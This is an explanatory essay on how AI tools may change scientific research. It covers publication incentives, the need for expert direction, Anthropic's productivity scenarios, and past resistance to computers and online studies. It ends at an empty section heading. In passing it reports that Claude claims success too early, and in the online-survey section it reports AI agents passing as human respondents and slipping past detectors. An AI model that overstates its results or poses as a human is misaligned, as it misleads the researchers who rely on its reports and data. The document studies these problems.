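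Another objection is that science can correct misunderstandings that individual scientists don't notice. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, a reply to a different article about scientists' illusions, argues that the article mistakes individual limitations for failures of the whole system. A biologist may have too much faith in a favourite theory, but rivals have good reason to challenge it. The objection is weaker in a monoculture, because the rivals may be using the same model and missing the same things.

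Researchers can also use AI to look for mistakes. In *Large language models are not the problem*, Peiris (2026), an astrophysicist at Cambridge, describes using Claude to test arguments and find gaps in reasoning before taking the improved arguments to a colleague. Peiris also leads a team that uses AI to write code. The team tests the code on cases with known answers, has other people review it and stores the final version where others can inspect it. The AI might write different code if asked again, but that doesn't matter once the team has checked and saved one version.

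Duede and colleagues used AI in this way themselves. Three of the four used language models to suggest strategies for their proofs or to look for mistakes in them, while Crockett used none. Their own model gives this practice some support, because easier checking speeds up refinement, and papers in the model become more thorough when refinement is faster.

The value of AI checking depends on what the AI examines. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that, in an experiment with 936 AI agents, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. Running the code is also a more independent check than asking one language model for its opinion of another's paper. Neither check can show that a field has neglected 60 of its 100 hypotheses, because that requires somebody to look at what the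 field isn't studying.

### Are publication incentives to blame?

Many people who share the critics' worries about weak papers don't blame AI. Peiris argues that astrophysics had a quality problem long before language models, because universities and funders reward scientists for publishing a lot. A professor with a large grant, for example, can hand every passing idea to a student and collect the papers, even if neither learns much.

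Peiris thinks the hardest part of science is working out which problems matter and which papers not to write. If AI can reproduce a scientist's contribution by running an existing method on new data, the scientist was already contributing little. Peiris accepts that AI may bring more such papers, but calls this a difference "of degree, not of kind". Some routine work teaches students things they can't learn any other way, so the important question is whether they are learning from it or just doing it.

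Others make similar arguments about research in general. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the case against counting papers predates AI, as does the strain on publishing. The magazine *I, Science* reports that an editorial team at the journal *Organization Science*, led by Claudine Gartenberg, warned that AI will increase the volume of papers wherever institutions put publications ahead of rigour. In *LLMs and the work of science*, Bresnahan (2026) says that AI involvement alone is very weak evidence of whether research is good. Bresnahan would ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the authors understand the work and take responsibility for it.

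Critics of AI often accept this diagnosis. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, another of the model's creators, told reporters that language models are rarely the problem themselves and mostly expose problems science already has. Castellacci and colleagues add that universities find it easiest to count the things AI increases. In *Could AI slow science?* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

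AI makes bad incentives more damaging by reducing the effort needed to write a paper. It also makes weak papers harder to recognise because, as *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, sophisticated language is no longer a reliable sign of quality. According to 李, James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist who edits two journals, has seen submissions grow about ninefold and regards more than 90% of them as AI-generated junk.

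Better incentives might not prevent the result Duede and colleagues predict, either. The researcher in their model gains from the scientific value of papers, not from their number, and still refines each one less. If a university stopped counting papers and somehow measured the total value of a scientist's work, it would not change that choice.

Bergstrom proposes that committees deciding on permanent posts ignore how many papers a candidate has written and read the five best. In the worked example, the researcher who writes eight papers in 120 weeks would get credit for five of them, or 300 points. Writing only five and refining each for 15 weeks would earn 395, so the researcher would slow down. But the total value of the work would fall from 480 points to 395. The rule therefore makes sense only if rough papers burden other scientists in ways the model leaves out, or if a few excellent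 papers are worth more than their point totals.

Reformers who agreed on such a rule would still need time to introduce it. Duede and colleagues expect a period of mismatch because scientists can change their habits faster than institutions can change their policies. Peiris would start with norms that scientists can adopt themselves. Under these norms, they would disclose their use of AI and be able to explain and defend every analysis in their papers, whichever tools they used. Peiris does not defend using systems that design, run and write up whole projects with hardly any human oversight, because there may be nobody who understands how the evidence led to the conclusion.

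## The dispute over how long expert direction will be needed

Peiris objects to research that nobody understands, but researchers disagree about whether, and when, an expert's understanding will come to add little to the result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Anthropic quoted when it introduced its science blog, thinks researchers have entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their work but still needs them. Some scientists doubt that the era will be brief, because they think expert direction determines whether AI-assisted research is worth anything. Others expect researchers to delegate more and more until they give little direction.

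### Goals that change and standards nobody wrote down

A chemist might ask an AI agent to find a catalyst that raises the yield of a reaction. The agent tests 200 compounds, and one lowers the yield but leaves a trace of an unfamiliar by-product. The agent discards that compound because it was told to look for a higher yield. A chemist who saw the by-product might abandon the original goal and spend the next year studying the by-product instead. The chemist couldn't have told the agent to look for it, because nobody knew it existed. Asking the agent to report "anything interesting" helps only if the agent can tell what chemists would find interesting.

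Chemists learn judgement partly from failed experiments and colleagues' reactions, and they publish little of either. Reinhardt, in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, writes that papers describe successful outcomes and omit most of the process behind them, such as adjusting equipment or noticing something odd. A model trained mainly on papers is therefore exposed to few of the decisions that made the work good. According to NDTV Profit, the physicist Schwartz found that Claude reports success too early and can't be trusted to judge what is interesting, so he advises scientists to supply the "taste" themselves.

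David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute has a more fundamental objection. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, he describes science as a shared human practice that depends on researchers' values, including their views about whose questions deserve answers. Even if a better model could predict which disease a funding committee would choose to study, that would not mean the committee should leave the choice to the model.

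On this view, better tools make direction more important. A researcher who spends three months on a poor question has many chances to notice the mistake, but an agent may finish the project before anyone asks whether it was worth doing.

The weak point in the argument is the inference that AI can't learn these standards because they are unwritten. Doctoral students learn them when supervisors reject their ideas, and developers could collect similar feedback for AI. An agent can also change its goal partway through a project. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask ChatGPT what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but usually supply the idea themselves once they are developing a specific question. In Claude Science, work on ideas and hypotheses makes up about 8% of sessions, roughly the same as its share of research time, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026),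 a Chinese account of Anthropic's report on scientists. These figures don't measure the quality of the AI's ideas.

### When checking is easier than finding

The case for delegation starts from the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A person looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 could try dividing it by each prime in turn, and would succeed at the 24th, 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

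If a machine can check the answers, an unreliable AI can be part of a reliable system. An AI that solves a problem in only 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The checker discards the failures, so no person has to read them. Developers can use the same checker in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Mathematics suits this approach especially well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Schwartz accepts that models may now be solving long-standing problems.

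Anthropic's researchers found a related pattern across science. They had a language model judge which task in each pair of research tasks AI could do better, then used the results to score and rank the tasks. 新智元 reports a correlation of 0.78 between a task's score and its suitability for reinforcement learning. Language models helped produce both measures, so some of that correlation may come from their shared assumptions about what AI does well.

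The argument also depends on the checker being accurate. In the example of 300 attempts, about three answers would be right. If the checker accepted 1% of the wrong answers, it would pass about three of those too, and about half the accepted answers would be false. Most sciences have checks less reliable than this, or much slower. The public-health researcher with the 400 patients had no software that could check whether an estimate of a walking programme's effect was correct.

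Supporters of delegation reply that AI is improving quickly. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* goes further, arguing that if an agent can work as an autonomous researcher, the supply of researchers depends on computer chips and data centres rather than on how many people a country can train.

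AI research is a favourable case, however, because programmers can run code and measure the result within hours. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that human researchers were still in control and used the models mainly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. It also expected autonomous work to play a larger part soon. METR warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the two sides disagree over the difference between such tasks and other research (Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026)).

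### The limit set by the remaining work

Even very capable AI can't speed up a project beyond the point where people are doing all the work that is left. If a project takes T hours and AI removes a share s of them, people still have to work (1 − s)T hours. In the time that used to produce one project, they can now complete at most:

1 / (1 − s)

If AI removes 38% of the time a project takes, researchers can complete at most 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6, projects in the time one used to take. The limit rises to 2 when AI removes half the time and to 10 when it removes 90%, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. Expert direction could remain essential while taking very few hours. Ideas and hypotheses take up only about 7% of research time, so if experts kept all of that work and AI did everything else, a field could in principle produce 14 times as much.

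This sum counts all the removed hours as saved, but somebody has to check what the AI did. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, calls checking a "new-ish bottleneck", because AI makes new types of error in unexpected places. If AI takes over 15 of a scientist's 40 research hours and checking its work takes five, the real saving is 25% and the limit falls to 1.33. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even Anthropic employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They can't delegate much more unless they leave some of the output unread or find a quicker way to check it.

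A bottleneck of this kind may also help explain a gap in METR's findings. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but Anthropic's models were improving at only 1.9 times the earlier rate. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the first is based on personal estimates for the newest model and the second covers a year.

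### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to whole disciplines. Its researchers defined five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, and assumed that these cut the human hours in a task by 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% respectively. They used the capability ranking to assign each task a level. They estimated that current models could take over between 27% and 52% of research hours, with a median of 38%. The hours come from a catalogue of research tasks that Althoff (2026) published as open data in *SciNet*.

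The researchers also charged for the AI. They assumed that an agent costs $30 an hour and a researcher $95, and that an agent needs 0.2 hours to save a person one hour. Each saved hour then costs $6, about a sixteenth of the researcher's pay. In its simplest form, the limit with a fixed budget becomes:

output compared with no AI = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/16)

At 38% this comes to 1.55. If AI does everything, it comes to 16, the source of the report's most striking figure. That ceiling depends on the price of AI and would double if the price halved.

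The table gives 新智元's figures for output under each scenario, as multiples of output without AI.

| Field | Current AI, adopted everywhere | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | nearly 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

Laboratory sciences gain least in the two more ambitious scenarios because people still have to do the physical work. That work takes 38% to 41% of research hours in chemistry, materials science, biomedicine and agriculture. If AI did the other roughly 60% instantly, the simple limit on the speedup would be 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 times.

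Anthropic's estimate for these fields is higher, at three to four. The simple limit assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of physical work, but a chemist with cheap simulations might run more of them and fewer experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this. Jones is also one of the lead researchers on Anthropic's report. In his model, output compared with no AI is:

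1 / ((1 − s) + s × cᵏ)^(1/k)

Here c is the cost of AI relative to a person, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how strictly one kind of work limits the rest. At k = 1, nobody can replace experiments with simulations, and the formula gives the simple limit again. With k = ½, s = 0.6 and c = 1/16, it gives 3.3, within Anthropic's range. The same flexibility would help computer science exceed the fourfold limit one might expect when AI does 75% of the work.

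How much flexibility scientists have is uncertain. The economists Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) and Tonetti fitted a model to the history of automation in the wider economy. They found that "weak links", the tasks still done by slowly improving human labour, hold back growth even after machines have taken over most other tasks.

Benjamin Jones's model also suggests that extending AI to more research tasks would matter more than improving it at the tasks it already does. With AI doing 38% of the work and k = 1, doubling its efficiency at those tasks raises output only from 1.55 to 1.58, while having it take over another 10% of research time raises output to 1.82. Faster data analysis will therefore do little to raise output in a laboratory whose scientists already delegate most of their analysis to AI.

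Robots could relax the physical limit, although they can't speed up biological processes such as ageing in mice. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a Ginkgo Bioworks service that runs experiments on automated equipment from a plain-language request, and a laboratory Parallel Bio is building where robots work around the clock. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, only 1% saw AI delivering value in the wet lab, compared with 54% for regulatory documents.

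Anthropic presents all this as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital notes that the model doesn't fully account for equipment, materials or the quality of hypotheses. The 38% saving applies only to research time. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* reports that researchers spend 63.4% of their time on other duties, so the saving is about 14% of all working hours, or less than a day a week, rather than the two days 新智元 suggests.

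The arts are more informative than chemistry for the dispute about expert direction. They gain least from current AI, at 1.35, because so much of the work is interpretation, but they reach 15 to 16 when AI does all the non-physical work. Since the arts need no laboratory, the whole difference depends on assuming that AI will learn to interpret as well as scholars do. Defenders of expert direction reject that assumption, and the scenario gives them no reason to accept it.

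### What scientists expect

Of the 528 scientists Anthropic asked, about 38% thought AI already matched top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expected it to do so by 2030. They were much more divided about when AI would carry out whole projects independently. About 40% expected this by 2030 and 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it would never happen. Scientists who use AI less than this group may be more doubtful.

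Anthropic employees and the American public disagree less about what AI can do now than about what it will soon do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* compares surveys of 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults. About a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, conduct and publish a study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten employees expected AI to do research by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The employees may be better informed because they see unreleased models, but they also work for a company whose value depends on such expectations.

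### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Both sides expect AI to do well where a machine can verify the answer, so more computer-checked proofs wouldn't settle much. A better test would give the same agent an open-ended problem in a field such as ecology. An ecologist would direct some runs, a capable scientist from another field would direct others, and the rest would get no direction after the first request. Ecologists who didn't know which runs were which would rate the results. If the ecologist's advantage shrank with each new generation of models, that would support the case for delegation. If an expert's advantage shrank only when experimenters repeated the test in programming or mathematics, easy checking would explain the change, and the argument from unwritten standards would still hold.

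Testing whether experts choose better research questions than AI would take longer. A funder could ask a group of experts and an AI to propose 50 projects each, fund some from both lists by lottery, and check five years later which results other laboratories had used. Defenders of expert direction should expect the experts' projects to do clearly better, even when the same AI agents carry out both sets of projects.

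Supervision hours are easier to record but harder to interpret. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% could mean that Claude needs less direction, or that Anthropic's employees have become willing to give less. Laboratories could tell which explanation is right by tracking supervision time together with the share of results that an independent team reproduces. If supervision fell by half and the same share of results was reproduced, the hours cut were probably unnecessary.

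## What earlier resistance to computers and internet-based research shows

Supporters of AI compare it with earlier research tools that scientists resisted at first. The comparison is reassuring only if scientists stopped resisting those tools because their objections were mistaken. Resistance can also fade because users fix the fault that critics complained about, the critics retire, or everyone gets used to a fault that is still there.

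The social psychologist Martin Bauer took a more favourable view of resistance in *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), a collection of studies on nuclear power, computing and biotechnology. He compared resistance to acute pain, which signals that something is wrong and makes a person change what they are doing. A person in pain can be wrong about its cause, and critics can likewise be right that a tool has a problem but wrong about what the problem is. It therefore matters both whether an objection was true and what researchers changed in response.

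### Computers at Brookhaven

In December 1965 *Physics Today* published *The Computer and You*, Spinrad's survey of what scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York thought of computers. The laboratory had fourteen digital computers and five more on order. Spinrad, who led its computer systems group, sent a questionnaire to more than 400 scientific staff, and about half replied.

They disagreed sharply. A solid-state physicist wrote that students were tackling problems that would have been out of the question a few years before. A high-energy physicist could not think of "any important advance in science due to computers". That claim was already doubtful, because two years earlier the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had used a computer to show that tiny differences in starting conditions can lead to completely different weather, a founding result of chaos theory.

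Other complaints were harder to answer. A 27-year-old theoretical physicist worried about programs that many people had extended over several years, until nobody knew exactly what calculation they performed. A chemical physicist thought colleagues believed their data were beyond question once a computer had processed them. Psychologists now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Another physicist said the work of scientists who used computers heavily was hard to follow, so readers had to take more of it "on faith".

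About two in three respondents saw a continuing danger that computers would make people's thinking sloppy. However, Spinrad began the question by stating that everyone had seen this happen, and offered only two answers, that people were outgrowing the problem or that the danger continued, so respondents who had never noticed any sloppiness had no answer that fit. One chemist who chose "continued danger" wondered whether the same people would have thought just as sloppily without a computer. Most respondents (82%) considered the computer-related papers they read technically as good as other papers.

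Scientists in the first two decades of their careers spent more of their research time using computers than more senior scientists did, and only about one in ten of the most senior knew how to program. Yet over 90% of all respondents wanted at least some of their students to learn to program. Only about 20% said they preferred science before computers, but those aged 50 or more who expressed a preference were evenly split. In a laboratory like this, resistance would have declined as people retired, even if nobody had changed their mind.

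The young theorist's worry proved justified. In 2006 the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang and colleagues retracted five papers because a program their laboratory had inherited had swapped two columns of data, producing the wrong protein structures. Scientists kept using computers, and many journals now ask authors to share their code, which gives other scientists a chance to find such mistakes.

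### A proof that nobody could read

Mathematicians had a similar dispute after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, used a computer to help prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border always have different colours.

They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They showed, largely by hand, that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The computer then showed that it couldn't contain any of them, because a map containing one could be coloured with four colours as long as all smaller maps could. So the smallest map needing five colours can't exist, which means that no map needs five. The computer's part took more than 1,000 hours, and no person could repeat it by hand.

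The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of a proof. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, which means reading it through and seeing that the conclusion follows. Now they had to trust a computer for an essential step, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko accepted the theorem but thought it rested partly on a kind of experiment.

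Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it and has no bearing on whether it is a proof. If Teller was right, mathematicians could keep their concept of proof and needed only another way to check proofs.

It took them almost three decades to find a fully satisfying one. Readers found mistakes in the part of the argument Appel and Haken had done by hand, and the two repaired them. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up trying to verify the original and produced a simpler proof, with 633 arrangements and programs that others could run. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in a formal language, and a proof-checking program called Coq verified every step, including those that earlier proofs had left to ordinary programs.

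People can't survey Gonthier's proof either. They accept it because they only have to trust the small core of Coq, which many others have used and examined. Tymoczko had described the situation correctly, and mathematicians responded to the worry by building a more trustworthy tool.

### Slow beginnings online

Scholars were also slow to adopt the internet. Stephen Harter, an information scientist, found in 1998 that most early peer-reviewed electronic journals had had almost no effect on their fields, judging by how rarely anyone cited them. This was understandable, since many of the journals were new and small, and most older literature existed only on paper.

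Researchers' reading changed as more material went online. Carol Tenopir, who had studied scholars' reading habits since 1977, found that the number of older articles they read held steady for 20 years and then rose for ten, according to Open Access News' *Online researchers have access to more articles but cite fewer* (2008). Much of the apparent resistance to online research may have been researchers waiting for the tools to become useful.

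Psychologists were just as slow to collect data online. Skitka and Sargis (2006), in *The Internet as Psychological Laboratory*, found that only 22 of the 1,401 articles published in the American Psychological Association's journals in 2003 and 2004 used data from the web. By 2014 online surveys and experiments had become common (Gosling and Mason, 2015, *Internet Research in Psychology*). In between, psychologists tested many of the objections.

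### Six doubts about online studies

Early critics suspected that people who answered questionnaires on the internet were unusual, careless or dishonest. In 2004 Samuel Gosling and three other psychologists tested six such preconceptions against evidence. They compared 361,703 responses to a personality questionnaire on the web with 510 samples from published studies that used traditional methods. For some of the preconceptions, they also drew on other researchers' results.

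| Preconception | Finding |
|---|---|
| Internet samples lack diversity | They were more diverse than traditional samples in many respects, such as sex, but did not represent the whole population |
| Internet users are maladjusted, isolated or depressed | They did not differ from non-users on markers of adjustment and depression |
| Results depend on how the web page presents the questions | The findings were the same in two different formats |
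| Participants are not motivated | Careless responses did little harm, and feedback on their scores gave people a reason to answer seriously |
| Anonymity compromises the data | This was a real problem, since people could respond repeatedly, but researchers could detect and remove repeats |
| Results differ from those of other methods | They agreed so far, but psychologists needed more data |

The results in the table are more mixed than Gosling and Mason suggested when they later wrote that the early concerns had turned out to be unfounded. The worry about anonymity was correct, and the samples were diverse only compared with psychologists' usual samples, which were often their own students. But that was the relevant comparison for a psychologist choosing between a web page and a classroom. Gosling was hardly a neutral judge, because he had been one of the first to run a study online, in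 which 1,640 pet owners rated their pets' personalities. The main findings are still credible because the comparison was large.

The fourth finding depended on why people took part. The 361,703 participants were volunteers, and many wanted to learn about their own personality, so lying would have given them a useless result. Most online studies now pay participants, who may earn more per hour by answering faster and lose nothing if their answers are false. The finding was right about the participants of its time, but it may not apply to paid ones.

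### How standards answered part of the objection

Other psychologists worked on the real faults of web experiments. In *Standards for Internet-Based Experimenting*, Reips (2002) drew on the method's first years to recommend sixteen standards, and listed remedies for its main disadvantages. For example, experimenters could guard against repeat submissions by handing out passwords, asking for identifying details and checking whether a person's answers were consistent.

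Dropout was a subtler problem, because it can make randomly assigned groups differ by the time they are tested. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 500 people to read an interesting text and 500 to read a dull one, then tests their memory. In a laboratory, nearly everyone stays to the end. Online, 200 of the people with the dull text may close the page, and they will tend to be the least patient. The remaining 300 are more patient on average than the 500 in the other group, so the dull text may seem easier to remember than it is.

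For such cases, Reips recommended a warm-up in which everyone does the same preliminary tasks, so that most of those likely to drop out do so before the experiment itself starts. Experimenters can also compare dropout rates between groups, since a large difference may mean that motivation is distorting the result.

A researcher could check whether volunteers from one website were unusual by advertising the same study on several sites with different audiences and recording where each participant came from. If the results agreed, self-selection probably mattered little. This check doesn't cover people who never see any of the sites or never take part in studies. Reips also advised researchers to use a laboratory when they needed special equipment, tight control of the setting, or to talk immediately with anyone who left early.

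These standards made the objections more precise. A reviewer could ask how many people had dropped out of each group, instead of whether psychologists could trust the internet.

### Did online journals narrow science?

The sociologist James Evans raised another objection, about science as a whole, when he reported in *Science* in July 2008 that online access had narrowed the literature researchers built on. He also co-authored the 2026 *Nature* study that links AI with a narrower collective range of research.

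Evans used 34 million articles, their citations from 1945 to 2005, and records of when journals had put their issues online. As more of a journal's issues went online, researchers cited newer articles from it, and fewer different ones. With each extra year of back issues online, the average age of the articles cited fell by about a month. Open Access News quotes a prediction that another five years of online issues would reduce the number of the average journal's articles cited each year from 600 to 200.

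The proposed explanation was that people browsing printed volumes in a library come across articles they weren't looking for, some of them relevant, while an online search takes them straight to the articles they want. Links then lead them to work that others have already cited, so researchers may agree sooner and overlook more work.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, three researchers in Montreal, soon reported the opposite in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008). They counted citations to more than 27 million papers. In 1990, 23% of papers in natural science and engineering received 80% of the citations in those fields. By 2005 it took 28% of papers to reach 80%, so citations had become more dispersed. Medicine and the social sciences followed the same trend, while the humanities showed no trend.

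### Why the measures disagree

Part of the confusion comes from uncited papers. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all papers receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper receives them all. Researchers who start from published papers include the uncited ones, while those who start from reference lists miss them because uncited papers don't appear in any list.

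Suppose ten papers come out in each of two years. In the first year, five papers receive four citations each and the other five receive none. In the second year, five papers receive four citations each, four receive one each, and one receives none.

The table also includes the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which both Evans and Larivière and colleagues used. It is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of all citations:

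HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If five papers share the citations equally, each has a share of 0.2 and the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. With ten papers, it would be 0.1. Regulators use the same index to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one citation | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | More dispersed |
| Gini coefficient, all papers | 0.50 | 0.35 | More dispersed |
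| Gini coefficient, cited papers only | 0 | 0.28 | More concentrated |
| HHI | 0.20 | 0.15 | More dispersed |

No paper lost a citation, and four were cited for the first time. The third measure still makes citations look more concentrated, because it compares only cited papers, and these four enter the comparison with the fewest citations.

Kozlowski and colleagues found the same reversal in real data from 1980 to 2020. Concentration rose by 4% to 7% when they measured it from reference lists and left out uncited papers, but fell by 5% to 8% when they included those papers. The share of papers still uncited after ten years dropped from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010.

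This can't fully explain the dispute with Evans, though. Larivière and colleagues found that the HHI, which ignores uncited papers, also fell, whether they counted citations received or references made. The more important difference is that Evans looked at whether citations to a journal changed as more of its issues went online, while Larivière and colleagues looked at how citations as a whole changed over the century, whatever the cause.

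Both findings could be right. Suppose that growth in the number of papers and longer reference lists would have raised the share of papers that get cited from 50% to 70%, but online searching lowered it by five points, to 65%. Evans could then correctly report that online searching narrowed citation by five points, and the Montreal group could correctly report that the share of papers cited rose by 15 points. The Scholarly Kitchen commented at the time that both results also make theoretical sense, because popular papers attract more citations, but better searching makes obscure papers easier to find.

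Larivière and colleagues admitted that they had no data on online availability, but still concluded that Evans's effect was either marginal or an artefact. Their overall trend is better evidence that the effect was marginal than that it was an artefact, because a small effect can exist within a larger trend in the opposite direction.

They offered better evidence in a letter to *Science* in January 2009. In fields that had gone online earliest, such as nuclear physics and astrophysics, the age of references fell during the 1990s but rose again from 2000 to 2007. Any effect of online access on the age of citations in those fields may therefore have been temporary. The association Evans found could also have had other causes. The blogger Bill Hooker suggested that rising prices had forced libraries to cancel subscriptions, leaving researchers with the same few expensive journals.

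The most alarming forecast did not come true for the literature as a whole. Kozlowski and colleagues found that concentration fell between 1990 and about 2005 or 2010, while most journals were going online. After that it levelled off or rose, depending on the method. Nobody has established how much online searching contributed to either trend.

### The return of doubts about who is answering

In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI can pass as a human survey respondent and could threaten online survey research.

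Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that AI poses challenges for surveys but think Westwood and others have overstated them. They distinguish between a person who gets AI help with some answers, an AI agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates inside a survey company's panel with no human involvement. The third would need to build a credible history and avoid looking suspicious across many surveys. They think Westwood demonstrated something much closer to the second. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents others from checking the claims.

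After *PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026, its writers posted it themselves. One works for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies, and another used to advise the company.

Prolific also funded a study to measure the problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported in April that the study had flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. A later version of the study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, gives 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% for every other source. The flagged responses were mostly poor, and looked more like the output of the simple automated programs that have been a problem in online surveys for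 years than the output of modern AI.

Prolific's detector correctly identified all 125 test surveys that AI completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. A detector that misses 1% of AI responses would have about a 28% chance of catching all 125. There is greater uncertainty about how well the detector works on agents unlike the five in the test. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result, and that outsiders can't verify it because the company hasn't released the detector. The study also recruited participants with high approval ratings, so researchers who are less selective may get worse data.

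*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at people who use AI to help with their answers. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share hadn't grown over time. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

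This is strong evidence against the idea that AI had already ruined online research by early 2026, at least on a well-run platform. But more than three-quarters of the participants also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers didn't see those conversations. People who cheat a lot may also be less willing to share their histories. Some studies can also be badly affected even when the average is low. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that repeatedly found answers evidently written with AI, in up to 45% of submissions.

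How AI-assisted answers change a result depends on the study. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced the measured effect of a treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. The average effect falls by a tenth because a tenth of the responses aren't affected by the treatment. At 1%, it would fall only to 0.396. But another simulation they cite projected that AI help would inflate a result, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that true effects are always a little larger than measured ones.

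There is little to stop the problem from growing. Workers received payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for other submissions. Researchers paid in all 60 cases where the study's instructions had clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made. About half the assisted submissions included ratings, multiple-choice answers or other restricted responses, which Prolific's tool for detecting AI help doesn't examine.

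Older quality checks may even make AI contamination worse. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that for two decades researchers treated careful, coherent answers as good data. In the Prolific study, AI outperformed people on nearly all measures of quality. A researcher who keeps only the most consistent and attentive respondents could therefore exclude tired people and keep AI responses.

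### What happened to the objections

| Objection | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computers bring no important advances | Refuted | They made whole new kinds of research possible |
| People who answer online are maladjusted | Refuted | They did not differ from non-users on the markers tested |
| Online results will not match traditional ones | Largely refuted | The two agreed in most comparisons |
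| Nobody can survey a computer's proof | Met by new standards | Mathematicians wrote proofs that a small, trusted program can check |
| Online participants repeat a study or drop out | Met by new standards | Experimenters learned to prevent, detect and report this |
| Nobody knows what a program calculated | Returned | Code sharing helps, but AI can now write code faster than people read it |
| Nobody knows who is answering | Returned | The respondent may now be getting help from AI, or be an AI |
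| New tools narrow what researchers study | Returned | Citations spread out overall, but similar concerns now apply to AI |

The objections that failed were mostly about what a tool couldn't do or who used it. Those that led to new standards, or came back later, were mostly about whether anyone could check the results. This pattern fits Bauer's comparison with pain fairly well. Critics of web studies were wrong to expect that participants would be depressed loners, but they had good reason to worry about data from participants nobody could see.

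Some objections therefore faded because they were mistaken, but not all did. Some faded without anyone testing them. Spinrad asked scientists whether computers made people think sloppily, but nobody at Brookhaven compared how people reasoned about similar problems with and without a computer. Scientists' later enthusiasm for computers doesn't show whether that worry was wrong.

The critics also did not foresee that online studies would lead psychologists to use questionnaires more and observe behaviour less. Messeri and Crockett describe this shift, which was not among the six preconceptions. Testing a tool only against its critics' objections can therefore miss ways it changes a field for the worse.

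### Where the comparison with AI fails

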